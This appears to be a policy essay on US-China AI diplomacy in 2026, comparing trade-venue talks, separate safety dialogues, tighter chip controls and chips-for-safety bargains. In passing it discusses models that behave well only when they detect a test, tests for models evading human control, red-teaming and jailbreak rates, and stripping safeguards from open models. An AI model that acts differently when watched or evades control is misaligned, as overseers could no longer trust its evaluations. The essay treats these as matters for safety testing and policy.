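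In his September statement, Bessent also spoke of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He did not explain the phrase, but bifurcation could mean that a business has to build the same product twice, for two incompatible sets of rules and technology. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes remarks from November in which he described the aim instead as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The second aim is more realistic because the hardware is already dividing. AsiaOne reports him saying that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips as they tried to build their own.

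### Bessent's argument from the American lead

Bessent has repeatedly attributed the talks to the American lead in AI. In his June speech in New York, he said that China was willing to discuss AI because of this lead, "so we have to stay ahead". He said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety or job losses. In September, shortly before he led the talks in Manhattan, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as quoted in Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). A week later, he told Axios that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to discussing "shared risks".

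These remarks contain both an account of China's motives and a reason for Americans not to fear the talks. The second is easier to defend, because a government that believes it is ahead can exchange warnings about accidents without looking weak and tell critics at home that it has made no concessions.

The timing fits poorly with this argument as an account of China's motives. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese models were about 15 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If China had been willing to talk because it was behind, its interest should have faded as the gap closed. Instead it agreed to a formal dialogue and an incident channel that same September. This is only a rough test, because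 benchmark scores can hide a larger gap on the hardest tasks and China was still behind.

Geopolitechs reports an explanation opposite to Bessent's. It says some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. On that reading, the United States wants to talk because China is catching up, and because American controls on dangerous models would achieve little if criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese one. Both explanations may be partly true, but two countries with vulnerable banks would want to warn each other about attacks even if neither were.

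### What Beijing gains

Chinese officials have said little about why they accepted this venue. In May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "as two leading AI powers" the countries needed to work together on developing and governing AI. He described them as equals and left out Bessent's point about who is ahead. In September, when American AI companies urged a slowdown, the foreign ministry called for "open and inclusive development" and warned against "fear-mongering". The commerce ministry did not explain the choice of venue in its September statement either, but it listed the AI dialogue alongside tariff cuts, the two new boards and the extension of the truce.

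At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan said that official talks matter because they give a "green light from the top in China". Without it, Chinese officials and researchers may be reluctant to discuss sensitive work with Americans. Chan was speaking about official dialogue in general, but a vice-premier's involvement gives that signal clearly.

The economic talks may also suit China's complaints. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation in Geneva mostly criticised American restrictions on China's AI industry, while the Americans wanted to discuss misuse. In the economic talks, Chinese officials can raise those restrictions with trade negotiators, even if the Americans refuse to reconsider them.

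A trade label could also make the talks easier to explain to other countries, because follow-up meetings under a trade mechanism look more modest than a bilateral AI framework. Some Chinese analysts worry that such a framework would look like a "G2", with two powers writing rules for everyone, and would undercut China's support for the United Nations and its standing among developing countries.

Beijing may also prefer negotiators to engineers because trade officials exchanging general warnings would learn much less about China's AI. Former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Some Chinese experts fear this, and suspect that joint tests of models could be used to collect intelligence. But this explanation fits poorly with the July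 reports that China wanted technical talks, so the choice of venue may just reflect which American was in charge.

### Do the negotiators know enough about AI?

Much of the useful work on AI safety is too technical for trade officials. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Brookings audience that the two countries could compare how they assess whether people might lose control of a model, how they test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and how they build sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers try out dangerous systems.

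If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a good score is little evidence of how it will act in use. A government that receives such a score from the other side needs to know how the testers disguised the test and how they checked that the disguise worked. A tariff specialist is unlikely to know what to ask. Even agreeing on what counts as a frontier model, the easier first step that Paul Triolo expected from the talks, requires some knowledge of how developers train and measure models.

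Trade negotiators can reasonably answer that they rarely understand all the science behind what they negotiate, and that they bring experts who do. An official negotiating pesticide limits on imported fruit, for example, brings a toxicologist. At the same Brookings event, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for AI talks at this stage, citing a lack of data and differing views of the risks. He suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. This gives the economic venue some indirect support, since trade officials often negotiate standards.

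Moving AI to diplomats would not solve the problem by itself either. Geopolitechs reports that some on the American side complained after Geneva that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials and had not seriously engaged with the risks of frontier models. The complaint is second-hand and comes from one side, but it concerns a meeting devoted entirely to AI.

The United States has suitable specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and had evaluated DeepSeek V4 by May. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so Bessent would have to borrow its staff from Lutnick.

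The reply about the toxicologist is sound in principle, but so far there is little evidence that either government has brought such specialists to the talks. Xinhua's readout from Manhattan names three senior officials and no specialists. The lower-ranking officials who may have met the next day could have included some. Rubio said in November that the two sides had discussed AI safeguards "at a technical level", but diplomats often use that phrase for any meeting below ministerial level, whether or not an engineer attends.

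### Would they put a deal ahead of safety?

The other worry is what economic officials want. Trump judges Bessent partly by whether he produces agreements, and Bessent considers Chinese progress a greater danger than safety risks. A negotiator in that position has reason to settle whatever the presidents can announce and leave the difficult details for later. The incident channel fits this pattern, since two months after announcing it the governments had still not published details of how it would work.

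Bessent's defenders can reply that two months is a short time, and that he has a direct interest in preventing an attack on American banks. In May he said he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety". Nothing in the record suggests that he has given up a safety measure to win a trade concession. The governments announced the channel while the tariff lists were still unfinished, so he did not withhold it for leverage.

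That record is only partly reassuring, because the AI commitments have required so little that neither government had anything to gain by dropping them. A harder case would arise if an American company reported a serious AI accident two days before the presidents were due to sign a tariff agreement. A prompt warning could help Chinese engineers protect their systems, but it could also embarrass Trump and spoil the signing. If the Treasury ran the channel, the official deciding whether to send the warning would work for the man who had negotiated the tariffs. The two governments could reduce that conflict of interest by agreeing in advance which incidents require a warning and letting a duty officer send it without asking the negotiators.

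## The case for keeping safety talks separate

A more thorough way to avoid that conflict of interest would be to have technical experts, rather than trade negotiators, discuss AI risk, while other officials handle chip controls, tariffs and market access. MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar, and Schonander, a former American diplomat, proposed this in July 2026. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment had made a similar case on the eve of the Beijing summit, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). His colleague Matt Sheehan named the approach "AI safety in parallel" and explains it in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

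### Parallel action

Under parallel action, each government adopts a safeguard, such as testing, because it believes its own security requires it, whatever the other government does. The two sides still talk so that each can borrow good methods and find out roughly what the other is doing.

The United States set a precedent during the Cold War by cooperating with the Soviet Union on locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks as an example of making a competitor safer out of self-interest. A rogue Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks even if it got nothing in return.

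Offering concessions in exchange for safety measures could delay measures that a country would have adopted anyway. Suppose Chinese developers could add a filter that blocks requests to attack banking software. The filter would cost some money and annoy some honest users, but Beijing would still require it because criminals threaten Chinese banks too. If Washington then offers extra chips in exchange for the filter, Beijing has a reason to delay it until the two sides reach a deal. The United States would then be giving up chips for a filter it could have had without offering anything. Washington could also hold back its own safeguards to use them in negotiations.

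Parallel action works only if a government gains enough from a safeguard to adopt it on its own. That is plausible for a filter that protects domestic banks, but less so for keeping the weights of a powerful model private. Keeping them private would protect foreigners as well as Chinese citizens, but Chinese developers could lose many of their users abroad. China would bear the whole loss for part of the benefit, and parallel action gives it no extra reason to do so. MacCarthy and Schonander do not solve this problem. They want experts to work together on making open models safer, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, but they would not press China to stop publishing them.

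Sheehan also doubts that safeguards obtained through a trade deal would be effective. The dangers change with each generation of models, so governments have to keep working on them, and he expects little from a government that does this only as a concession. For example, a developer that tests its models only because it has to can choose an easy test.

Beijing's suspicions are another reason to keep safety talks separate from chip controls. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that an account on social media with ties to CCTV, the state broadcaster, has cautioned against letting talks on safety turn into a new form of technological containment. If the same talks covered chips, Chinese officials could easily see any American safety proposal as an attempt at containment. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore apply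 their rule to both countries, saying that China should not use the talks to get chips and the United States should not use them to hold back Chinese models.

### What the experts would discuss

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three risks: help with cyberattacks; help with making or using biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. Sheehan would add tests of whether a model can deliberately evade human control. The officials would compare how they test models for each danger before release. They would then compare remedies, including ways to train models to do what their users intend and to confine those that do not.

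Sheehan thinks American officials could also learn from how Chinese regulators run their system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models. He points out that China has built this system over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. He does not want the United States to copy it, since parts of it conflict with American values on free speech.

Safety talks would need the same people to keep meeting. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI in national security, with consistent teams on both sides. The head of the American team described the first 11 rounds at an event transcribed by Brookings (2025). Early on, neither side could be sure what the other meant by basic terms, so they wrote a glossary together. Officials may need one too, because they cannot yet agree whether the subject is "AI" or "super intelligence".

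MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to include technical specialists from the main government agencies and officials senior enough to speak for those agencies. They blame mismatched delegations for the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting, and in July a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, made them worry about another mismatch. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more elaborate structure, in which a coordinating group oversees subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Singer wants American developers to advise their government, partly because they can tell when an answer would give away a trade secret. He adds that officials should remember that the companies have their own interests.

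Several subjects would stay off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude Chinese access to the strongest American models. Such access might help China repair its software, but it is politically impossible in Washington. Even Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, agrees that the talks should not cover them.

### An example: testing for help with cyberattacks

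Suppose both governments want to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced criminal hack into a bank. Testers could build a copy of a bank's network, cut off from the internet, and ask two groups of novices to get in, one using the model and the other using only ordinary search tools. If the first group succeeded much more often, the model would be adding to the danger. A red team would then try to defeat the model's safeguards and get forbidden help from it. The testers would repeat all this when the model was updated after release.

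Singer and the AI researcher Christina Knight describe a similar experiment for biology in their Foreign Affairs article, *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). It measures whether AI helps people with varying expertise make dangerous compounds faster than they could from published literature, with harmless experiments standing in for dangerous ones. Their rule for exchanges is that governments should share how they look for a danger and keep back the specifics of what they find. Applied to the bank test, the rule might give this division:

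| Part of the test | Each side could share | Each side would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The network | How to seal it off and compare the two groups | The layout and defences of real banks |
| The red team | How to organise it, and how to use other AI models to try more attacks | The exact prompts that got past the safeguards |
| The results | How to judge what level of help is dangerous | Software flaws that nobody has repaired |
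| The remedies | Content filters, usage limits and checks on what an AI agent may do | The model's weights and inner workings |

The hardest question is whether to share the prompts. A prompt that defeats an American safeguard could help a Chinese intelligence agency misuse an American model. But without seeing it, a Chinese developer may not discover that its own model has the same weakness. Kyle Chan would share more than Knight and Singer. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, he suggests exchanging examples of prompts and outputs from attempted misuse. Chan means prompts written by criminals, while Knight and Singer mean those written by testers, but a prompt works equally well whoever wrote it. One compromise would be to share a prompt only after developers have fixed the weakness it exploits.

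Sheehan suggests judging doubtful items by how much they would improve a model's safety compared with its capability. By this test, a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but experts can still make a rough comparison for each item. A design for a content filter would pass easily. A set of realistic hacking exercises might fail, because a developer could use it to train a model as well as to test one. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise argue that the danger of cooperating depends on the area.

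Chinese models seem to need better safeguards. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safeguards drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model, 94 percent of the time, and from comparable American models 8 percent of the time. But Chinese developers may not lack the knowledge to improve. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered the lab's findings similar to his company's.

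Yet only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with at least one release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. Some of the others may have tested without publishing. If they did not test, the more likely reason is that nobody required them to, and American advice on red teams would not change that.

### Talks that bind nobody

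Sheehan accepts that experts could meet for years without either government having to do anything. He treats binding agreements as a "bonus" and admits that his approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops. But he argues that the most important decisions are made inside each country, and that talks can still improve them.

Safety talks can also calm suspicion. A Chinese official may say that Beijing takes cyber risks seriously, but the Americans have no reason to believe it. If the official's experts can explain how they seal a test network and what went wrong the last time, they have clearly done some work on the problem. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from trust in its intentions. It does not guarantee that the other government will act. Without any such information, though, each side's leaders will tend to assume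 that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

MacCarthy and Schonander leave open the possibility of firmer commitments, including limits on releasing models, once regular contact has restored some trust. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, suggests a working group that begins with low-stakes information sharing and builds up to closer cooperation. The history of the unofficial talks suggests this could be slow. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting, the only official session to come out of five years of dialogue.

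The weakness matters most for safeguards that slow a developer down. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin in November that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Abiri also warned that an idea that is already American policy stands in the way. Under parallel action, each government would decide alone what to require of developers. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, The Straits Times reported. A president worried about losing that lead might accept a safeguard that slows American developers if China accepted it too, but parallel action rules out asking China to do so.

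### Why leaders would bother

Talks also require leaders' time and political effort, and critics doubt that Beijing will commit these for safety alone. The title of Aaron David Miller's interview with David Rennie expresses this doubt bluntly: *China Doesn't Do Anything for Free* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander respond by citing Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which each side supported for its own reasons. The statement required neither side to give anything up. Even so, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, it took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere. But Beijing does not appear to have won looser chip controls in return. Two months after the statement, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion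 rule, which limited chip exports further.

Events in 2026 give some support to the case for separate talks. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September and, by Bessent's account, to the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The United States made no public concession on chips in return, and it had tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen understanding.

It is unclear whether it would have done so without trade talks, since both agreements came at summits that also dealt with tariffs. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent promised in November is much of what MacCarthy and Schonander want, but Bessent was also running the trade talks. So far the governments have kept chips off the AI agenda, but trade negotiators still handle AI.

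Knight and Singer want a cleaner separation, so that a dispute over another issue cannot stop the safety work. They suggest bringing in experts who are close to government but outside it, and using Britain's AI Security Institute as a go-between when relations are bad. A narrow format has some Chinese support. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, quotes one Chinese expert who calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on specific risks, including how to evaluate safety. The Chinese government also asks for technical talks, but Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy noted, after both sides had restricted each other's AI, that the government has not set out a clear public agenda for them. Sheehan advises walking away if the Chinese side turns out to want only chips.

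### Common standards and red lines

Advocates of separate talks disagree about how similar the two countries' rules should become. Sheehan cares far more about each country getting better at building AI safely than about both doing the same things. MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks should not even aim for shared norms. Paul Triolo hopes the two governments will define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, but MacCarthy and Schonander think it is too early for that.

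Singer compares AI testing to crash tests for cars and wants some baseline standards. Knight and Singer point out that Boeing and Airbus compete while following shared safety rules. Chan supports common guidelines, though not binding ones. His reason is that criminals will look for whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions. This is a serious problem for parallel action, because each government would set its own restrictions.

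MacCarthy goes further in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), which he wrote alone and published on the same day as the joint article. He proposes that a neutral body set safety standards and that authorised auditors certify models against them. This plan could follow the joint article's, because he too would begin by exchanging information without expecting agreement. But he would have the United States require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed before hosting them. A Chinese model that failed could lose much of its American market. Safety experts would then be deciding market access, and trade officials in both countries would want to join the talks.

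## The case for safety talks alongside tighter chip controls

Like MacCarthy and Schonander, Chris McGuire wants to keep chips off the agenda of the safety talks, but he doubts that talks alone will persuade China to limit its AI. He led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council after working at the State Department on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, he argues that Washington should discuss safety with Beijing while cutting off China's access to American computing power. He calls the cutoff "maximum pressure".

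McGuire thinks China will not accept limits while it believes it can catch up, and that tighter controls would widen the gap until it no longer believed this. If China then feared American models, it would want limits on both sides. It would keep to them because it would expect the United States to detect and punish any breach.

### Why China would refuse limits now

McGuire accepts that the two countries share some dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States, and would treat any limit on their AI as arms control.

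McGuire argues that China's record on arms control is poor. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beijing refused to join nuclear talks with the first Trump administration, citing its much smaller arsenal (Panda, 2020, *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*). In a podcast debate with Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire added that China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, more than two decades after it opened for signature. He also writes that China often breaks the commitments it does make, but his article gives no examples.

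China's refusal to accept nuclear limits could count against McGuire's argument. Beijing declined them because it was weaker, and McGuire proposes to make it weaker still in AI. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist in *MAD problem* (2026) that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century and fear a deal that would keep China in second place.

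McGuire would probably answer that China must not only be weaker but also have given up hope of catching up. In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, he writes that nearly every treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons came when the two sides were level and kept them level. The main exception was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow destroyed 1,846 missiles and Washington 846, and the treaty did not limit the air- and sea-launched missiles in which the United States was ahead. McGuire argues that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had concluded that the Soviet Union could not afford the arms race.

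The same history could support a different policy, because if most treaties came at parity, a treaty on AI may have to wait until China catches up. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an unsigned essay from the spring of 2026, draws roughly that lesson from nuclear weapons, though it does not propose helping China reach parity. McGuire rejects parity because of what China might do with it. He told Mallaby that managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than keeping a large American lead, given how actively China already works against the United States in cyberspace.

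Mallaby came away from a recent visit to China less pessimistic. He found company heads and academics debating how to keep models in line with human intentions. That shows some Chinese interest in safety, but not that the government would slow its own companies down.

### Three courses, and the Cuban precedent

McGuire compares three ways of changing Beijing's mind. One is for Washington to loosen its chip controls, let China catch up, and hope that China keeps its side of an agreement and does not use its stronger models against the United States. McGuire rejects this as a gamble on Chinese goodwill.

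Washington could also leave the controls as they are and wait for a frightening event. McGuire writes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a ban on all but underground nuclear tests. The crisis gave both sides' leaders a sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe, and he thinks China's leaders lack any comparable experience. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, made a similar point to The Economist, citing the safety standards that followed the Bhopal chemical disaster and the Chernobyl meltdown. McGuire does not want to wait, because an accident bad enough to change Beijing's mind could be terrible.

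The incident channel fits poorly with this part of the argument, because it resembles a modest version of the 1963 hotline and Beijing agreed to it without a catastrophe. McGuire could reply that a warning line does not limit anyone's AI models. He makes much the same point about the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which he considers sensible but not a template for a deal that would constrain China's AI.

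He favours the remaining option, which is to tighten the controls. He would close every route by which Chinese developers still get American technology: legal purchases, remote access, smuggling, and chips that Chinese factories make with American tools. He does not consider parallel action, because he is asking how to make China accept limits it does not want.

### How far ahead is the United States?

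McGuire puts the American lead at eight months. That figure matches a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI borrowed a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It estimates a model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

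p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI applied the method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and some of them were not public.

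An eight-month lead can mean a large difference in capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's. McGuire's own later estimates of the lead range from six months to a year.

He also writes that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives similar but more detailed estimates, which McGuire made by multiplying the number of chips each company would produce by the power of each chip. Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 if it made two million AI chips, and under 3 percent if it made one million, which McGuire considered more realistic. Huawei's output is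 even smaller relative to that of all American firms, because Google and Amazon also make chips. In Senate testimony in June 2026, David Feith separately estimated it at roughly 1 to 2 percent.

These figures cover only the chips China makes, not the American chips its developers buy, smuggle or rent. Those American chips help explain how China can be only months behind while producing so little itself, and why McGuire expects so much from closing the loopholes. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. If AI capabilities double every four months, as he writes, an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable.

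But McGuire does not show how he gets from lost chips to extra months, so the larger lead is a judgement rather than a measurement. Chinese companies might also make up some of the loss by distilling American models. Froman and McGuire discuss this problem in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, where McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training and developers still need chips for the rest and to serve their customers.

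Washington has not tried McGuire's policy. It tightened its rules in November 2026, but that month Reuters reported a House committee's finding that Washington had approved the sale of almost 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers in six months.

### Anthropic's argument about time

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo of 14 May, also calls for tighter controls, partly because they would leave more time for safety work. It argues that when Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to impose rules that might make them lose their position.

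Suppose Washington required three months of safety testing before a company could release a new model. If the United States were eight months ahead, the delay could use up more than a third of its lead. If it were 24 months ahead, the delay would use up an eighth, and the rule would be much easier to defend in Congress.

The memo estimates that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its hopeful scenario, American companies release powerful new models in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules for the technology. The memo also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and argues that they go best when the United States is well ahead.

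Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it sells access to its models and competes with Chinese developers who often charge less. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the memo's hopeful scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". The memo also recommends that the government promote exports of American AI, which would help Anthropic's sales but not give anyone more time to test a model.

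These points don't refute the argument about time. A bigger weakness is that American companies also race each other. If China fell two years behind, Anthropic would still compete with OpenAI and Google, and any of the three might cut its tests short to release a model first. A federal rule could slow them all equally, so a larger lead would help safety mainly if Washington used it to make such rules. Trump's reluctance in September to add guardrails fits the memo's claim that a close race discourages regulation, but a president might be just as reluctant to risk a larger lead.

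Ding also doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he quotes a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that adding competitors to an AI race can make it more or less dangerous, depending on the conditions. This is a good reason to distrust simple rules about races. But the finding concerns the number of competitors rather than how far ahead the leader is, so it does not settle whether a longer American lead would help.

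### Pressure outside the room

McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, yet he relies on them to change what China will accept there. This is linkage by threat, since Washington would keep widening the gap with China to make Beijing accept limits. Although the controls would not be on the agenda, Chinese negotiators would still have them in mind.

Most threats of this kind come with an offer to lift the restrictions if the other side complies. In July 2025, for example, the United States lifted its restrictions on chip-design software after China promised more minerals. McGuire proposes no such offer. He compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build. This implies that the chip controls would stay in place after a safety agreement, so China would get no chips for signing. If Washington did offer to ease the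 controls, Chinese officials would want to negotiate how far and how soon, and the talks would again include chips.

McGuire answers that China would gain limits on the American models it had come to fear. The controls also serve a defensive purpose, so Washington could keep them in place even if Beijing never signed. That makes the pressure credible, but it also gives Beijing less reason to concede, because the controls would stay whatever it did.

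### Would either side want the bargain?

McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in these negotiations. It is therefore hard to see why a United States two years ahead would restrain itself. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research group, already argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. A president who believed that would be even less willing to sign an agreement after the American lead had grown.

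The best reply is that some limits would also protect the leading country. A model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon would threaten Americans whichever country it came from. Washington might agree to block the release of such a model if Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of theirs. The news site Domino Theory reports that McGuire told Politico a larger lead would let the United States write the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. Washington would then be accepting only limits it had already chosen. It could plausibly choose to ban the release of certain models, but it would be much less likely to choose a limit that slowed American research.

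China would have more reason to worry about being cheated. McGuire expects superior American models to help detect Chinese violations and fear of reprisal to deter them. A much weaker China could neither detect American violations nor deter them. In 2002 Washington withdrew from a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences so that it could build systems the treaty banned, and Russia, by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, could not stop it. Chinese strategists who blame arms control for the Soviet decline would see McGuire's plan as the kind of deal they warn against. Fear might also push China towards sabotage instead of a treaty. *Before parity* argues that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage.

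China would not need to trust the United States if it could check American compliance for itself. The 1987 missile treaty was the first major arms control agreement to rely on binding, intrusive verification. The Economist suggests that an AI agreement might use inspections or report data-centre activity to an international umpire. A ban on publishing certain model weights would be easier to verify, because anyone can see when a company posts a model for download. Checking what a company trains in private would be much harder, and McGuire himself says that an agreement reached today would be impossible to verify. Ding adds that inspectors might one day rely on monitoring devices inside the chips, and that tighter export controls would make such cooperation harder.

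## The case for trading chip access for safety commitments

McGuire would keep the chip controls even if China signed a safety agreement. Sebastian Mallaby, who debated him, would consider easing them to get such an agreement. China has objected to the controls for years, but its officials have not publicly offered safety commitments in return for chips. The idea of an exchange comes mainly from analysts in the United States.

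### How Beijing sees the controls

Chinese officials regard the controls as an attempt to contain China's development in the name of security, so they have raised chips in meetings that the Americans wanted to devote to safety, as at Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side at Geneva, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. That department handles the whole relationship with Washington, so chips were an obvious subject for its diplomats to raise.

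Thorbecke reports that in July 2026 Xi said the world must keep AI under human control, and that he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". Thorbecke connects these phrases with Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls. On this view, a government can take the dangers of AI seriously and still reject the chip controls as a remedy.

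State media have been blunter. In June, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked Anthropic's memo for recommending tougher measures rather than dialogue. An October commentary from China Economic Net, a state-run news site, argued that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for the two countries to cooperate. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues more mildly that Washington should not view every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment or ideological competition".

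These are complaints about the controls, and none of them specifies what concessions would secure a safety agreement. On 28 September, four days after the Washington summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was willing to keep talking to the United States. Xinhua's report of his remarks does not mention chips.

Yuyuan Tantian, the social media account that had warned against containment, did not ask for chips either when it discussed the new dialogue in CCTV News' *玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026). It was mainly concerned with who writes the rules, and argued that standards written by the United States without China would not win wide acceptance. It also wanted the two governments to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to. That last demand goes further than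 anything the governments have announced. Washington could meet it by suspending chip deliveries after a failure to report, but Yuyuan Tantian did not suggest this.

Some Chinese experts would oppose a large bargain. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said in September that the dialogue was not ready for a comprehensive agreement or an "AI grand bargain", according to ifeng's *美方在中美经贸磋商提出AI安全通报机制 中方学者称技术可行但需对等原则* (2026). He wanted officials to discuss different issues separately, on the principle of reciprocity. An American offer of chips might therefore meet suspicion in Beijing as well as opposition in Washington.

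### Mallaby's proposal

Mallaby, a financial journalist, supported the controls in a Washington Post essay in January 2023. Shortly before the Beijing summit, he told The Wire China that he had come to doubt them, saying China had produced strong models anyway and was only about six months behind. During eight days there promoting a book, he also had about 30 conversations on AI, in which people often brought up safety before he did.

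Mallaby admits that this was a small sample. The man who translated his book into Chinese warned him that the concern was confined to an elite and that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate. Mallaby therefore claims only that officials in Washington are wrong to be certain that China has no interest in safety, and that they should find out by trying to negotiate.

The case for offering China chips in return for safety commitments starts from two separate dangers. China might use powerful AI against the United States, or criminals and terrorists might. During the Cold War, Washington handled the Soviet threat mainly through deterrence, and it worked with Moscow to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to others. In his podcast debate with McGuire, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Mallaby argued that the Biden administration had to choose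 between these two aims for AI, and that by depriving China of chips, it gave up the chance to enlist China's help in keeping dangerous models away from everyone else.

Open models are his main worry. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in an attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off their access. Nobody could have done that if the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model.

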